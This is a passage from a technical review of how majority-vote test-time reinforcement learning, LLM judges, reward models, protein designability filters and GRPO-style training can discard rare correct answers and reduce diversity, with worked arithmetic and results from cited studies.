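Lin and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy gained by voting is an "illusion of learning", because the models mainly become more reliable at problems they could already solve. This conclusion depends on how learning is defined. In the last row, Qwen3-4B gained 36 points while "learning" 0.4% of the problems. A problem counted as learned only if it started below 15% and finished at 50% or more, so one that rose from 20% to 95% didn't count. A problem counted as degraded if it started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 points. The 31-to-1 ratio therefore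 compares a narrow definition of success with a broader definition of failure. Going from 20% to 95% is a large improvement for someone using the model, but the narrow definition is closer to what matters to someone hoping that it will discover new answers.

Llama's loss is also hard to determine because the published figures are inconsistent. Its degraded problems lost 63 points on average, so they can't have finished above 37% on average. Another 36.4% of the problems stayed below 50%. Even if the model solved all the others every time, its final accuracy would be below 48%, but the published figure is 52.1%. Perhaps the figures come from different points in training.

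Other experiments suggest less damage. Zuo and colleagues had reached 61.6% with the same model and test. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after training, a Llama model of the same size still solved about 90% of the MATH-500 problems that its initial vote had got right, along with some that the vote had got wrong. That study used a different training rule and measure, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, it is safer to say that voting makes a weak model worse at some problems it could initially solve than to say that it does so for half of them.

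Majority voting seems to harm stronger models less, presumably because their most common answer is more often correct. Wang and colleagues also ran ordinary TTRL on the maths questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but fell from 53.6% to 46.0% for the 3-billion version and from 39.5% to 10.9% for the 1.5-billion. Multiple choice may be especially risky for a weak model because its wrong answers are spread over only a few options, so lucky hits are less common.

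Degradation is worst on problems that are moderately difficult for the model. The model solves these often enough that the correct answer could win the vote, but it also makes a plausible mistake that can get more votes. Less is lost on very hard problems, where the model produces few correct answers for the filter to remove, and on easy ones, where the correct answer usually gets the most votes.

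### The extinction window and the flip rate

Lin and colleagues use the term *correct-answer extinction window* for the early period in which the correct answer still has a chance of winning the vote. They recorded how often it won on problems that ended up degraded or that the model never mastered. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, this rate started near 58% and fell almost to zero by the final third of training. Some of this decline follows from selecting problems that ended badly, but the starting rate shows that the model often had the right pseudo-label and lost it. Problems that degraded rarely recovered.

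The *flip rate*, the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one training step to the next, is a possible warning sign that requires no answer key. In the example with shares of 30% and 40%, the two answers would swap places at about one step in four. After the wrong answer's odds doubled once, they would almost never swap. So the flip rate is high while the answers' shares are close and falls once one answer is well ahead. In Lin and colleagues' runs, it typically peaked early and collapsed before test accuracy visibly dropped. On MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of Llama's samples when the flip rate was high, and 3.3% after it had collapsed.

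The flip rate falls whether the correct or the wrong answer wins, so a drop shows only that the vote has settled. If the wrong answer dominates from the start, there are few flips and no warning. This is common. Early in training, the wrong answer already held at least half the votes in about 70% of the problems that later degraded. A novel correct answer that appears in one sample out of 64 will hardly ever cause a flip.

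### TTRL-Guard

Lin and colleagues built a fix, TTRL-Guard, based on this signal. It tracks each problem's flip rate over the last five steps and changes the training in three ways.

First, the method reduces the rewards for problems whose winning answer keeps changing. If the winning answer changed in two of the last five steps, the reward falls by at least 20%. This slows the lock-in but doesn't change which answer gets the reward.

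Second, it gives a small reward to runners-up while the flip rate is above 30%. A runner-up needs at least 8 votes, a quarter of the 32 solutions used in each update. In the example, the correct answer would usually qualify, with about 10 votes out of 32. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time would reach 8 votes about once in 7,000 steps, or once in 70 if the threshold applies to all 64 votes, and would be rewarded only if the flip rate was also high at the time. So this rule protects correct answers that are already fairly common, but almost never rare ones. Popular wrong answers also qualify. When the researchers gave the minority reward too much influence, accuracy fell.

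TTRL-Guard skips most updates for problems that once had competing answers but now have a clear winner. This limits further damage if the winner is wrong, but it doesn't restore the answer that lost.

For Llama on MATH-500, the share of problems with a moderate or large decline fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, and accuracy rose from 52.1% with ordinary TTRL to 57.3% with TTRL-Guard. Averaged over four tests, TTRL-Guard improved on TTRL by 5.1 points for Llama, 3.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.1 for Qwen3-4B. It mostly preserved existing abilities rather than adding new ones, as the share of MATH-500 problems that Llama learned rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. Lin and colleagues say the method works best when a model starts out solving roughly 30–70% of the problems.

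### Sampling noise and a wrong majority

A vote can fail because the sample is too small or because the model's most probable answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues analysed the two causes separately for questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the chance that a single sample is correct and *m* the number of votes. For γ > 0, the vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−2*m*γ²) if ρ = 1/2 + γ, and at least 1 − exp(−2*m*γ²) if ρ = 1/2 − γ.

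When each sample is 60% likely to be correct, a majority vote over 65 samples is wrong at most 27% of the time, and a vote over 1,025 samples is wrong at most about once in a billion times. When each sample is only 40% likely to be correct, the same limits apply to how often the vote is right. More votes remove noise, but they don't change which answer the model produces most often. In the 40% case, noise helps, because the correct answer can win only by chance.

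Wang and colleagues designed a training method for the first problem. It makes more cautious updates when the winning answer has a small share of the votes, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. They acknowledge that a large wrong majority looks just as reliable as a large correct one, and that the two generally can't be distinguished from inside the loop. In one training run on AIME 2025, almost all of a small Qwen model's pseudo-labels were wrong throughout, yet its samples became nearly unanimous and its accuracy fell to zero.

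Several other repairs change how the votes count. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) introduced SCOPE, which gives more weight to solutions that the model wrote with high confidence. It also splits the solutions into subgroups and chooses a pseudo-label for each from a random resample of all the answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SCOPE raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.5% under TTRL to 22.5%. Removing the confidence weights lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and removing the subgroups lowered it by 5.8. One likely reason the subgroups help is that resampling adds noise to the vote, so a runner-up sometimes wins. In a separate analysis of the same model, the share of correct pseudo-labels rose from 25.4% to 30.7%, so more than two thirds were still wrong. A mistake the model makes habitually can score well on confidence, just as it can on loss.

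*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding agreement only when the consensus is strong, and adding negative labels to steer the model away from some of the other answers. A strict threshold would prevent training on the 40% answer in the example, but not on a wrong answer with 90% of the votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that voting discards information, since a 33 to 31 vote produces the same pseudo-label as a 64 to 0 vote. Keeping all the counts would preserve that difference, but it still wouldn't show whether the leading answer is correct.

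### Adding evidence from outside the vote

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, weighted votes using evidence that doesn't depend on how common an answer is. For each solution, a second language model writes a short Python program that tries to recompute the answer from the problem statement. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, the solution gets five votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and training proceeds as before.

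Counting each verified solution as five votes and each unverified one as a single vote can reverse a wrong majority. For example, 30 of 100 samples might be correct while 40 share one wrong answer. If the check verifies 60% of the correct solutions and 20% of the wrong ones, the correct answer gets 30 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 5) = 102 votes and the wrong one gets 40 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 5) = 72.

Voting with verification beat ordinary TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and test that Liao and colleagues tried. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for ordinary TTRL, but the gain on MATH-500 was only from 73.0% to 74.6%. The advantage was larger on a set of logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, where the verifier translated each solution into constraints for an automatic logic solver. Ordinary voting lowered accuracy on these puzzles from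 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting with verification raised it to 78.5%.

Where the tool is used matters. When the researchers let the model run code while solving problems during training, and then took an ordinary majority vote over the results, the model performed worse than with TTRL. It could now make programming errors as well as mathematical ones, and the vote reinforced both.

A language model checking an answer can be wrong even when it runs code, because the interpreter may correctly execute a program that calculates the wrong thing. The verifier's judgements were only about 73% accurate for the Qwen maths model. A still smaller verifier often just copied the proposed answer into a print command, so the check confirmed the answer whether or not it was correct. Average accuracy with that verifier was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% under ordinary TTRL.

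Verified solutions get five votes each, and unverified ones still count, because using only verified solutions was less reliable than giving them a moderate weight. Some correct solutions fail the check, and some wrong ones pass. But any finite weight limits how rare a winning answer can be. With a weight of five, a correct answer that has less than a fifth of its rival's samples always loses, even if the check makes no mistakes. If 5 of 100 samples are correct and 40 share one wrong answer, the best possible result for the correct answer is 25 votes to 40. A weight of ten would raise that to 50 votes to 40, but it would also let a few wrong solutions that pass the check outvote a correct majority.

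## Filtering by trained judges and predictors

Majority voting requires a program that can check whether two answers are the same. Models rarely produce the same essay, medical advice or design for a new protein twice, so developers score each output with a trained judge and keep the high-scoring ones. A judge could score one unusual output above a hundred similar ones, but its scores depend on the existing examples it was trained on.

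### How a judge arrives at a score

A language-model judge reads a question, one or two answers and some instructions. In a pairwise comparison, it picks the better answer, and developers often compute the score from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "A" and "B". In rubric grading, it checks a single answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria.

A reward model gives each answer a single number, *r*. It usually learns from pairs of answers that people have compared, on the assumption that

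P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Training adjusts the model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

Familiarity can affect these scores in two ways. A language-model judge spent most of its training learning to predict existing text, and *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) suggests that high-perplexity text often comes from domains the judge doesn't fully understand. A reward model's training constrains *r* only for answers that resemble the compared pairs, so its score for any other answer is an extrapolation and may be too high or too low. Both are good reasons to expect unreliable scores for novel outputs, but only experiments can show whether judges mark unfamiliar text down.

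### Judges and low-perplexity text

Wataoka and colleagues started from the known problem that judges favour their own answers. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Eight language models judged the same pairs in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first position. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's.

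Nothing in the prompt identified the author, so the researchers looked for a cue in the text. For each of the six judges whose perplexities they could compute, they grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared the judge's choices with the human votes in each group. Four of the six favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, as did all the newer Llama models the researchers added later. For those four, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers.

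Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference is essentially a preference for familiar text, which includes a model's own answers. But they couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference. They also didn't hold length or style constant, so the apparent effect of low perplexity may partly reflect some other feature that judges favor.

Later experiments suggest that perplexity is only part of the explanation. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria with known answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, judges read a program and predicted whether it would pass each test. The researchers measured how often a judge wrongly predicted a pass, then divided the rate for the judge's own programs by the average rate for unrelated models' programs. A ratio of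 1 means no self-preference. For GPT-5 the two rates were 38% and 1.9%, a ratio of 20. Strong models make subtler mistakes, which explains some of this. But when the researchers compared only programs about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups.

They then tested the perplexity explanation on nine open-weight judges, using only the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each judge. If familiarity were the full explanation, the ratio should have fallen to 1.

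| Test set | What the judge checks | Ratio for low-perplexity outputs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Whether a program passes a test | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench | Criteria for medical conversations | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval | Instructions such as "no commas" | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

Self-preference persisted clearly for code and barely for medical conversations, and it disappeared for simple instructions. The matching is only approximate, because a quarter of all outputs is a wide band and a judge's own text may still be the most predictable part of it. The other three quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable figures. Pombal and colleagues also asked each judge whether it had written a given program. The answers separated the programs more clearly, with a ratio of 1.88 for a judge's own programs that it recognised and 0.72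 for those it didn't.

Style also affects self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured it as the share of comparisons a judge awarded to itself minus the share a panel of three other models awarded it. For Llama-3.1-8B, this excess was 18.7 percentage points, but it fell to 7.2 points when another model had rewritten all the answers in one uniform style. The rewriting changed the content very little, so more than half of the bias seems to have come from style. Chen and colleagues also found much less self-preference in larger models, with an excess of 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. However, GPT-5's results on code suggest that scale may not remove the problem.

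In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to an exam question, one in English and the other in another language, with instructions to ignore the language. When the question was in English, the judges usually leaned towards the English answer. For one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity on English–Chinese pairs was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity would account for about 9–16% of the variation in a linear fit. At equal perplexity, the judge still leaned towards English. Language added more explanatory power for Yoruba, which has far less text online, than for Chinese. Zhou and colleagues caution that their perplexity measurements are noisy, which would make perplexity look less important than it is.

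The evidence suggests that many judges overrate text that looks familiar. Perplexity accounts for some of that familiarity, and style, authorship and language each account for more. None of these experiments counted judges' mistakes on a set of correct and incorrect novel outputs, so they don't show how often judges wrongly reject new ideas. The closest case is a correct answer in Yoruba, which is unfamiliar in form but not in content. The missing error rate matters most where developers use judges to rank research ideas.

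A panel of judges can dilute one model's bias toward its own style, but not a bias that all its members share. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among judges from five model families, GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench fell from 20 to 4. But the judges still passed the same failed programs more often than chance would predict.

### Typicality bias in human ratings

Human raters may also prefer the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and connect it to older findings in psychology that people tend to like things they have seen before or can process easily. They model a rating of answer *y* to prompt *x* as

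*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α log π_ref(*y* | *x*) + noise

Here π_ref is the probability that a base model with no preference training assigns to the answer. If α is positive, raters score the more probable of two equally good answers higher.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating, and found that the one more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was roughly 0.6, and clearly above zero, with each of the two base models they used.

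Two correct solutions can differ in quality. A familiar explanation may be easier to follow, in which case it deserves its higher helpfulness rating. But it is a problem if a developer uses a reward model trained on such ratings to decide which solutions are correct, because the model also learns to predict the part of the rating that comes from familiarity.

The effect on training follows from the same formulation of reinforcement learning that applied to majority votes, with β controlling how closely the model stays to its starting point. The ideal policy is proportional to π_ref(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r*/β). Substituting the biased rating gives

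π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*)^(1 + α/β) × e^(*r*_true/β)

If two methods are equally good, only the first factor differs between them. Suppose the base model uses a textbook method four times as often as an unusual one, and treat each method as a single output. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so the ratio grows from 4:1 to 16:1 and the unusual method's share falls from 20% to about 6%. If α is twice β, the ratio becomes 64:1 and the share falls to 1.5%. An unusual method can still keep its 20% share under typicality bias, but only if its true reward is higher than the textbook method's by α × log 4.

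The experiment on Chatbot Arena compared judges with human voters. If the voters also favour familiar text, the difference between judges and voters understates how much the judges favour it.

### Designability in protein design

Protein design allows a more direct measurement of false rejection, because nature supplies a large stock of structures known to be possible. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape. Many designers generate the shape first and then look for a sequence that would fold into it. They filter the shapes with a test of *designability*:

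1. A generative model produces a backbone, which is the path of the chain through space without a choice of amino acids.
2. A second model, usually ProteinMPNN, proposes eight sequences that might fold into that backbone.
3. A structure predictor, usually ESMFold, predicts the shape each sequence would take.
4. A program superimposes each predicted shape on the original backbone and calculates the root-mean-square distance between corresponding atoms. The backbone passes if the best of the eight lies within 2 ångström (0.2 nanometres).

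The test involves no laboratory work. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) still uses this version, while *SimpleDesign* (2026) also reports results with a single sequence. Trying more sequences makes the test less likely to reject a good backbone. If each sequence had an independent 20% chance of passing, a good backbone would fail 80% of the time with one sequence and 17% with eight.

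ProteinMPNN and ESMFold were both trained on known proteins. A backbone that either model handles badly can fail the eight-sequence test even if a suitable sequence exists, so the test partly selects for typical backbones. *Generative Flows on Discrete State-Spaces* (2024) used this test in self-training. An early version of its protein model generated new structures, and the researchers added those that passed to the model's training data, each with its best-fitting ProteinMPNN sequence.

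### How many natural proteins fail?

Dilip, Varshney and Van Valen (2026), in *Adaptive Protein Tokenization*, state that only 60% of natural proteins pass the test. The test would then wrongly reject 40% of natural proteins, whose structures certainly can exist. But they give no data or source for the figure. They also give a distance of about 0.90 ångström for natural proteins, which is compatible with the 60% only if it is a median. If it were a mean, the 40% of proteins at 2 ångström or more would contribute at least 0.8 ångström to it, and the other 60% would have to average less than 0.17 ångström, which is implausibly precise.

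Other evidence suggests that many natural proteins fail the test, but it doesn't confirm the number. *Generative Flows on Discrete State-Spaces* found that original sequences from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of experimentally determined structures, did worse on the test than the sequences ProteinMPNN proposed for the same structures. Experimenters have observed each natural sequence in its structure, so when one fails, the predictor is most likely wrong.

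Reidenbach, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Synthetic Sequences Unlock Structural Diversity*, found a much lower pass rate in the AlphaFold Database, which contains predicted structures for natural sequences. When they refolded the sequences with ESMFold, only 26.6% of the backbones came within 2 ångström of the database structure. This test is harsher because it tries only the natural sequence for each structure, instead of eight designed ones. The target structures are also less certain, because AlphaFold2 predicted them. Even ColabFold, which runs AlphaFold2, matched at most about 65% of a random subset, so inconsistency in the predictors accounts for many failures. A pass rate of 60% is therefore plausible for natural proteins but not established, and the true rate surely varies with the sample and the predictor.

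The cutoff also rejects structures that are nearly right. Because the calculation squares each distance, one badly placed stretch can outweigh a good match everywhere else. For example, if 90 of a protein's 100 amino acids are off by 1 ångström and a loose loop of 10 is off by 6, the overall distance is √((90 × 1 + 10 × 36) / 100) = 2.12 ångström, and the protein fails. Such irregular stretches, called coils, are more disordered than the spirals called helices, so a strict cutoff probably favours proteins made mostly of helices.

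Near misses are common. *Generating Novel, Designable, and Diverse Protein Structures* (2023) also scored its outputs with a looser measure of overall similarity, and 33.8% of the structures generated by one version of its model passed that test but missed the 2-ångström cutoff. Designability also depends strongly on protein length, so *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* compares models only on proteins of the same length.

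### Which datasets cost diversity

Reidenbach and colleagues also tested how filtering affects a model trained on the surviving data. They trained the same protein generator on four datasets and had each version generate 500 proteins with sequences and side chains. A protein passed if the structure ESMFold predicted from its sequence matched the generated one. The researchers measured diversity as the number of structural clusters among the proteins that passed.

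| Training data | Approximate size | Pass rate | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold Database structures, natural sequences | 600,000 | 76.8% | 154 |
| Only the structures that pass the designability test | 160,000 | 72.2% | 120 |
| Natural sequences with ESMFold's structures | 160,000 | 71.0% | 132 |
| ProteinMPNN's sequences with ESMFold's structures | 460,000 | 81.2% | 267 |

Filtering for designability reduced the number of clusters by 22%. It also lowered the pass rate, although every structure in the filtered set was designable. The number of clusters per 100 passing proteins fell too, from 40 to 33, so the lower pass rate doesn't fully explain the loss of diversity. But the filtered set was only about a quarter the size of the original. A comparison with a random subset of the same size would have separated the effect of having less data from the effect of which structures the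 filter removed.

For the dataset in the last row, the researchers repaired mismatched examples instead of discarding them. For each structure, ProteinMPNN proposed four new sequences and ESMFold folded them. The researchers kept the sequence whose predicted shape was closest to the original, and replaced the original shape with the predicted one. They set no 2-ångström limit, so a structure that ESMFold couldn't reproduce exactly could stay in the data in an altered form. Compared with the original dataset, the number of clusters rose by 73%. A second model, La-Proteína, improved from 213 clusters to 283, and its pass rate rose from 81.0% to 92.2%.

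This is good evidence that agreement between sequence and structure matters and that discarding disagreements is a poor way to get it, but it doesn't show that the method preserves unfamiliar structures. The starting structures needed a high confidence score from AlphaFold2, and the refolded ones needed one from ESMFold. Reidenbach and colleagues describe the result as "confident regions of overlap between folding and inverse folding models". The diversity measure has the same limit, since it counts only proteins that ESMFold can reproduce. Both of their models produced proteins that were on average 66–70% helix. Dilip and colleagues call an excess of helices a known problem in models trained on predicted structures, because AlphaFold2 itself often predicts helices.

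### When the filter is worth its losses

Designers still have good reason to use the test, because making a protein in a laboratory and determining its structure costs far more than running a predictor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 designs would fold as intended, and the filter keeps 60 of those along with 5% of the other 900. That leaves 105 designs, of which about 57% would fold as intended. If the laboratory can make only 100 designs, it gets about 57 successes with the filter, compared with about 10 without it.

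Refolding also detects nonsense sequences very well. *PDB-Struct* (2023) generated sequences for known structures, predicted their shapes and measured how similar these were to the known structures on a scale from 0 to 1. ProteinMPNN's sequences averaged between 0.76 and 0.87, depending on the predictor, while random sequences with natural proportions of amino acids averaged about 0.07.

Some rejections are also correct. An AlphaFold Database structure is a prediction, so when ESMFold disagrees with it, AlphaFold2's prediction may be wrong. A generated backbone can also be physically impossible. Training on such structures would teach the next model errors. The 40% figure is for natural proteins, so it doesn't measure what share of rejected new designs would have folded.

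These arguments are strongest when a laboratory is choosing which designs to make. If it needs one working protein, it loses little when the filter discards 40 good designs and keeps 60. In self-training, the loss carries over to the next model, especially if the discarded designs share a feature such as long coils. Developers can check for this by running experimentally determined proteins through the filter and counting rejections by length and by proportion of coil. The check can't cover folds that nature has never produced, because nobody has a set of known-good examples to test.

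## How rare correct answers are lost even when the checker is right

Training on the answers an exact checker accepts can remove rare correct ones, because the checker can accept only what the model happens to produce. A judge can also reject a good answer because it looks strange, a mistake an exact checker doesn't make.

Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method in 30% of its attempts, by a rare method in 0.1%, and fails in the rest. An exact checker discards the failures and keeps every success, so the ratio between the two methods stays at 300 to 1 and the rare method makes up 0.33% of the accepted solutions. If a developer collects 100 accepted solutions, the chance that none of them uses the rare method is about 72%, since (1 − 0.0033)^100 ≈ 0.72. Training on such a set raises the probability of the common method. Because probabilities add up to 1, this lowers the probability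 of everything else, including the rare method.

In the other 28% of cases, the rare method makes up at least 1% of the training set, three times its usual share. On average, these cases offset the others, so the sampling isn't biased against rare answers. But losses are hard to reverse, because if the rare method falls to 0.01% of attempts, it will appear in only about 3% of such training sets.

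### The penalty for leaving the base model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards turns the checker's result into a reward *R*(*x*, *y*), which is 1 if *y* is a correct answer to problem *x* and 0 otherwise. Many versions also penalise the model for moving away from the base model it started as. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, give the general form. Let *q* be the base model, π the model in training and β the weight of the penalty. Training then maximises the average of

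*R*(*x*, *y*) − β × log( π(*y* | *x*) / *q*(*y* | *x*) )

over problems and over the answers that π gives to them.

The log ratio is zero for an answer whose probability hasn't changed. Doubling an answer's probability from 30% to 60% incurs a penalty of 0.69β each time the model gives that answer, while raising one from 0.1% to 60% incurs 6.4β. The penalty therefore discourages the model from turning an unlikely answer into its usual one, however good the answer is. It does very little to stop an unlikely answer from disappearing, because it is averaged only over answers the model still gives. Deleting an answer with a probability of 0.1% and spreading that probability over the rest adds about 0.001β to the average penalty.

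Even so, Wu and colleagues prove that the exact optimum of this objective raises the probability of every rewarded answer to a problem by the same factor, as the ideal update for majority votes does. If e^(1/β) is 10, the factor in the example is 2.7, so the common method rises from 30% to 81% and the rare one from 0.1% to 0.27%. Pass@*k* therefore can't fall for any *k*. Any losses must come from differences between real training and this ideal.

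### What a group of eight attempts misses

Real training, however, uses only a few attempts at a time. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of *N* solutions to each problem. Each solution's score is calculated by subtracting the group's average reward from the solution's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If the solutions are all correct or all wrong, their scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

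Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group causes an update without containing the rare method. If an attempt is correct with probability μ, and correct by the rare method with probability τ, the answer is

(1 − τ)^*N* − (μ − τ)^*N* − (1 − μ)^*N*

The first term is the chance that the group doesn't contain the rare method. The other two terms subtract the probability of groups that cause no update because every attempt used the common method or every attempt failed. In the example, the result is 42% with 2 attempts per group, 93% with 8 and 97% with 32. It falls to 36% with 1,024 because groups that large usually include the rare method. Groups of 2 do less harm because most of them cause no update.

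The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems. The last column covers instruction-following, logic puzzles and science questions.

| Training | Maths pass@1 | Maths pass@256 | Other tasks pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9% | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 67.3% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 61.7% |
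| GRPO, groups of 8, with the penalty | 37.2% | 72.0% | 60.0% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% | 63.3% |

With groups of 8, GRPO more than tripled pass@1 but lowered pass@256 on both sets of tasks. Adding the penalty restored pass@256 in maths with almost no drop in pass@1, but recovered only about 4 of the 15 points lost on the other tasks.

F-GRPO, the researchers' own remedy, multiplies each problem's update by (1 − the share of correct attempts)^γ. With γ = 0.5, a problem the model solves in 7 of 8 attempts gets a weight of 0.35, and one it solves only once gets 0.94. This limits the damage from further training on problems the model already solves and needs no extra sampling, but it doesn't find any rare answers. Larger values of γ may raise pass@256 further at the expense of pass@1. A competing method in the same comparison reached 73.8% on maths pass@256, with a pass@1 of 37.7%.

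### From lost methods to lost problems

Losing a rare method lowers coverage because the same model is used on every problem, and that method may be the only one that works on some of them. The loss doesn't noticeably lower pass@*k* on problems that the common method also solves.

Suppose method A solves 80 problems out of 100, method B solves the other 20, and the model chooses A 90% of the time. Its pass@1 is 74%, and with 100 attempts it solves nearly everything. If training raises A's share to 99%, pass@1 improves to 79.4%. But each problem that needs B then has a 63% chance of being solved in 100 attempts, so pass@100 falls to about 93%.

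In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proved a general version of this result. If each method solves some problems that no other method can, any shift between methods that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. Being the best method on some problems isn't enough, because a method that works almost everywhere could then replace the others without loss. When only methods that are worse than average overall can solve the hardest problems, the base model's pass@*k* overtakes the trained model's at a large enough *k*. If each problem had its own policy and updates were ideal, no success rate would fall.

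Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model solves. The theorem doesn't fully support this conclusion for real models, because the proof assumes a fixed list of methods, each with a fixed success rate on each problem, while a real model can get better at carrying out a method.

To test whether coverage can fall when there are no alternative answers to lose, Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes and accepted only one route through each. Pass@*k* still dropped during training, so the model was losing the only accepted solution to some mazes.

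### Rare proofs that pass and still lose out

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found that a model may lose a rare correct answer even when it samples that answer during training. They trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO on about 9,600 statements, with 32 attempts at each, and checked the proofs in Lean, which verifies every step. Training substantially improved the success rate with 1 to 16 attempts, but with the largest budgets, up to 512 attempts, the trained model proved fewer held-out theorems than the base model.

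The researchers then ranked the proofs in each group by their original probability and checked whether training had made the correct ones more likely. Training tended to raise the probability of the likeliest correct proofs but almost never that of the least likely, even though Lean had accepted both and they had earned the same reward. Nothing in the GRPO objective favours likely proofs, so the researchers suspect the optimiser, the procedure that turns scores into changes in the model's weights. A stronger penalty for diverging from the base model stopped coverage from declining but didn't raise it much, probably because training still failed to reinforce the rare proofs.

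### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues counted gains and losses by sampling many answers to each question from a base model and a trained one. A question counts as *preserved* if both models solved it at least once, *gained* if only the trained model did, *lost* if only the base model did, and *never solved* if neither did. For models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they used 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question in maths, up to 16,384 on the generated puzzles in Reasoning Gym, and 1,024 or 2,048 on the other tests.

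| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 175 and gained 48. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 93.3% of the 30 problems within 8,192 attempts, while ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems.

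Far fewer questions are lost than preserved, and some of the gains and losses are due to chance. A question that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts can be gained or lost just by sampling again. Chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain the gap between 175 and 48, but it could easily explain the gap between 23 and 16 for the Phi4 model. A lost question may also still be solvable, because after 8,192 failures the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.04%.

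Large budgets also make lucky guesses more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so thousands of varied guesses could include the right one without any valid reasoning. Some of the base model's extra successes may be lucky guesses. This objection doesn't apply to the Lean results, although they involve smaller budgets and a single model.

Training mostly improved reliability. On a hard set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL answered correctly on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involved counting animals' legs, ProRL's success rate with one attempt was 28%, compared with 4% for the base model. With 1,024 attempts, the base model reached 40% and ProRL 30%.

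Training also expanded what the model could solve on some tasks. On boxnet, a planning task, ProRL solved 49.2% of the puzzles within 16,384 attempts and the base model 34.5%, a wider gap than at 1,024 attempts. On graphs with 20 vertices, ProRL solved 88% of the problems on the first attempt and all of them within 8, while the base model solved almost none within 8 and 90% within 4,096. The base model would probably catch up on these graphs with more attempts, but for a user who can't run thousands of them, the improvement is in practice a new ability. Wu and colleagues suggest that training taught the model to combine steps it could already do separately, or to write answers in the required format. They cleaned up the base model's formatting before scoring, so simple formatting errors shouldn't explain the whole gap.

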